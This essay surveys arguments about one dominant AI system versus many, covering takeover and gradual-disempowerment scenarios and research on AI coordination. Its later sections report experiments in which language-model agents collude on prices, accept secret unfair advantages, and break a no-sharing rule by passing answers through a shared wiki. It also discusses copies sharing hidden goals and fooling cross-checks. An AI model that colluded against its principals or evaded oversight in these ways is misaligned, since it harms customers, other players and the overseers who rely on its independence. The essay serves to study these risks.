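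### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being *aligned*, meaning its values fit humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned. They prefer the second outcome because a critical mass of aligned systems might protect people from the rest.

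The argument depends on how many aligned systems people would need to be safe. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance of at least two is 26%, and the chance of at least three is only 7%, which is worse than the 10% chance with a single system. With thousands of systems, the aligned share would be very close to a tenth. People would then almost certainly be safe if they needed one system in twenty on their side, and almost certainly not if they needed one in five.

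One reader of the draft doubted that there would be a mixture of aligned and unaligned systems. If developers' alignment methods work, they will probably work for most systems, and if they don't, nearly all the systems will be unaligned. Having ten systems instead of one would then add little safety, because they would succeed or fail together.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have influence even among mostly unaligned systems by joining a coalition, as small states do. But small states usually have something to offer, such as ports, soldiers or votes. People will have plenty to offer while they own the factories and make the laws, but it is harder to see what a superintelligence would want from people once it could run everything itself.

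### Room for mistakes

The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls a world with one dominant AI system "AI monotheism" and a world with many "AI polytheism". In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he described alignment as almost the only thing that matters under AI monotheism. If a single system takes over and its values are wrong, nobody can try again. In an essay on the same subject, he argued that people could learn from failures in a world of many systems, because later systems could replace a flawed early one.

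He pointed out that hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw what today's language models would be like. If researchers then had had to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, they would almost certainly have failed. Instead, they had years of trial and error with weaker models and found methods that work reasonably well. He also compared unaligned AIs to criminals, whom a society can contain as long as most of its members cooperate.

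This is probably the best argument for several systems, but it holds only if people can survive the mistakes. A criminal with a knife and a criminal with an engineered virus have to be contained in very different ways. If attack is much easier than defence, a single unaligned system could do irreparable damage before anyone could learn from the mistake.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of putting one organisation in charge. That organisation could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects, and the contest to lead it would favour ruthless people. It would also probably test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so a deceptive system would be more likely to fool it.

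The essay also links centralised rule to totalitarianism and genocide. The comparison is loose, since no past regime has ruled the whole world. It may understate the danger, because foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and a world government would have no foreign enemies to remove it.

### Why many systems could be worse

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AI systems. They concede that if such wars were common enough, people might do better to gamble on a single winner.

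A war might also start by accident. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and have promised to answer any attack with total destruction. One country's system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, people retaliate as instructed. Critch argues that better sensors would help, but that the danger also comes from two distrustful countries relying on threats of annihilation.

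Peaceful competition also has dangers. Suppose that AIs whose only goal is expansion double their resources every year, while AIs that use a tenth of their output to help people grow a tenth more slowly. If the helpful AIs start with 90% of all resources, they will have less than half after about 32 years and only 22% after 50.

The helpful AIs could avoid losing ground in at least two ways. They could save now and help people later, as Christiano suggested in his argument about copying strategies, though people who need help now would have to wait. Or they could use their initial majority to impose rules on everyone, such as a tax that pays for human needs. Either way, they would have to act together while they were still ahead.

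### Failures with no culprit

Critch's other main scenario is the "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mostly with one another. They can soon build almost anything without human workers, and they sell people so many cheap goods that regulators struggle to show any harm. By the time people understand that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

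Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate to avoid being left behind. Every version ends the same way because companies compete to produce more, and if one held back, another would take its place.

In the fastest version, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. No system dominates, and each is strong enough to deter the others, but people have no such power, so the balance doesn't protect them and they die out.

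One critic asked where an aligned company would go wrong in this story, since it could automate just as fully, trade just as efficiently, and still use its profits for its human shareholders. This is a good objection to the idea that automation alone must turn companies against their owners. But a company can serve its shareholders well and still pollute air that everybody breathes, as many human-run companies have done. Even if every company were aligned with its owners, preventing that kind of harm would require laws that people could still enforce.

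### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI capabilities improved slowly and no AI tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they depend on people. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have often expanded education and political rights to get them.

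If AI did this work better and more cheaply, governments would no longer need people to do it. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, courts and army, and a state with advanced AI might not.

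Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer needed them. Making each AI do what its designers intended would not be enough either, because competition would still push companies and governments to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

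*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a public revolt could break that sequence. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI-run surveillance and security forces to make it harder. People could therefore resist much more effectively before those forces existed than afterwards.

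### Would the rivals check one another?

Several AI systems might cooperate against people, although the case for having several assumes that they would restrain one another. Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs may be able to work together far more easily than humans can, perhaps by merging into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals.

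Dai quotes Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to obey the law and respect property. Hanson hoped that the laws robots needed to keep peace among themselves would also protect people's property. But if AIs could keep the peace by merging or making unbreakable deals, they might not need those laws, and people would lose their protection. Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which could leave the safer AIs outside the most powerful alliance.

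Today's models cannot merge, and their ability to make binding deals is at an early stage. Researchers study such deals in games where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the simplest case, a program cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to one that cheats, because the other player's program would detect the difference and not cooperate. Human negotiators can't show each other their intentions this way.

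*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. However, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which such analysis was so unreliable that the best programs ignored their opponents' code. It also cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better were more likely to betray a partner they would meet only once. More intelligent systems may therefore find binding deals easier to write but also need them more.

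### Experiments on collusion

Researchers have learned most about collusion between AIs from simulated markets, where sellers can keep prices high by not undercutting one another. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues in which language models did this without being told to collude, and still did it when the instructions were worded differently.

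In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how robust collusion is when the sellers differ. In their experiments, "patient" agents aim for long-run profit, while short-sighted agents aim for immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal market data | 7% |
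| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Different aims, unequal information and a fifth seller all weakened the collusion. A gap in capability hardly affected it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This suggests that a weaker system may not restrain a stronger one, since it may find it more profitable to follow. But these two models were fairly similar, and neither could gain by destroying the other.

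The set-up around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries, revised their pricing only occasionally and faced agents like themselves. Regulators might therefore be able to discourage collusion by limiting what the agents see.

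High prices hurt customers but benefit the sellers who own the agents. Other experiments come somewhat closer to an alliance of AIs against their own owners. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models playing games a secret advantage to share with one partner, and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted the same advantage when the offer didn't mention unfairness.

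These results don't show that a model would betray its owner, because it may treat tricks as part of a bluffing game. It is also encouraging that most of the alliances GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 sought never formed. Both models usually accepted the secret hints, but they nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner, and Claude refused.

*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a larger group a private channel without telling them to collude. With about 58% of the models tested, the pair gained at least some advantage over the others, but roughly half the models would show this by chance if the channel made no difference. A judge looking for signs of collusion found a clear increase in only about 11% of the models.

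### Are copies of one model one system or many?

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that were not supposed to communicate passed information to one another through shared online spaces. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of this situation to study how the number of copies affects it.

Copies of one model took the same four-question quiz. Each had two of the answers in its private notes, and the rules forbade sharing. The copies could write on a shared wiki, but one copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. Nobody told them the other players were copies of themselves. Across five models, copies used another's answer in an average of 17% of the possible cases when there were two copies and 56% when there were 128.

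They did this without a plan. Copies of a model tend to pick the same title, much as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. When Tan and colleagues mixed two models, there was less collusion than the results for each model alone would suggest, because each model favored its own titles.

Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule against sharing was in place, but did so in 55% of cases once the researchers removed it. Across 14 models, the more capable ones did not collude more. Copies of a model have little reason to avoid colluding on a quiz, so nobody can tell from these results how they would behave if their owners were at war.

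Rival governments that run copies of the same model still count as separate systems in the balance of power. But in the thought experiment about alignment, ten governments using the same model share a single 10% chance. If the model had a hidden goal, every government's copies would have it, and the copies might recognise one another's moves without exchanging messages.

Copies also share weaknesses. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when copies check one another's work, they can make the same error and appear to confirm it. An operator would see several confident systems reach the same answer and have no reason to suspect a problem. A world with hundreds of owners but only two or three underlying models may therefore be much less varied than it looks.

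### The case for a single system

A single dominant system could end the race to build more powerful AI. At present, a company that follows strict safety standards risks falling behind one that doesn't. An authority with no serious rivals could spend years testing each system before using it.

A dominant system could also enforce rules on everyone. Suppose 50 groups each have an AI able to design a devastating weapon, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 40%. A dominant system that could stop 49 of the groups would reduce that chance to 1%. Having more systems raises the chance that at least one is good, but also the chance that at least one is disastrous. People should therefore want many systems if one good system can stop a bad one, and very few if it can't.

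The drawback of one dominant system is that everything would depend on the values of that system and the people who direct it. Alignment alone would not solve this, because an AI that perfectly obeyed a would-be dictator would be aligned with the dictator. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or help to overthrow them. A ruler with an obedient AI army would face neither risk from it.

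Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for a democratic world republic, so a single authority doesn't have to be a dictatorship. But the republic's constitution would have to be in place before anyone had the power to ignore it.

### What governments should do under each view

If the most capable system would win, governments have to act before anyone is far enough ahead to dominate. They could pool development in one international project, or agree in advance to share power. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that the United States and China should both prefer a deal while neither knows who would win.

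Suppose two countries are competing for the world's future resources, and each values a share s of them at √s, so that the first half is worth more to it than the second. If each has an even chance of winning everything, its gamble is worth 0.50 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or 0.71. Both would therefore gain from a deal to split the resources. If one country's chance rises to 90%, its gamble is worth 0.90 and a guaranteed 90% share is worth 0.95, so it gains much less from a deal. A country certain of winning would gain nothing. The deal also needs some way to bind the winner, which could otherwise take back what it had promised.

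If weaker AI systems can withstand a stronger rival, keeping leads small makes more sense. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* estimates the American lead over China at about seven months and argues that such a small lead is good because the two countries are more likely to agree on rules as equals. It notes that nuclear weapons were used only when a single country had them, and that the superpowers later agreed on measures to limit their spread. But this is only one precedent, and the world came close to nuclear war in 1962. A seven-month lead would also leave the two countries far from equal if AI progress sped up.

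Keeping leads small doesn't require giving everyone the best models. ISS African Futures wants near-equality between the two superpowers but opposes releasing powerful models that anyone can download. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think having more projects would shorten the lag between them, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous systems, or to detect and disable them. They also think more varied systems would be less likely to share a flaw, but developers might not be able to align them all by the same method.

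If the world is too unpredictable for long plans to work, a takeover would most likely be a fast attack, and governments should put more effort into defence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small piece of software at the core of some computer systems. It gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the rest, and there is a mathematical proof that this separation holds.

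Stronger defences would also be useful under the other two views, because an attacker would need more time. But Millidge notes that defences that stop an unaligned AI from attacking people would also stop an aligned AI from disabling its unaligned rivals. People would be safer from a sudden takeover but might have to live with dangerous systems for much longer.

None of these policies would stop people from gradually losing influence in a world where no system attacks anyone. To prevent that, Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on how much influence AI systems can accumulate and stronger human control over important decisions. They also want governments to start measuring the problem, for example by tracking the shares of economic output and major corporate decisions that come from AI.
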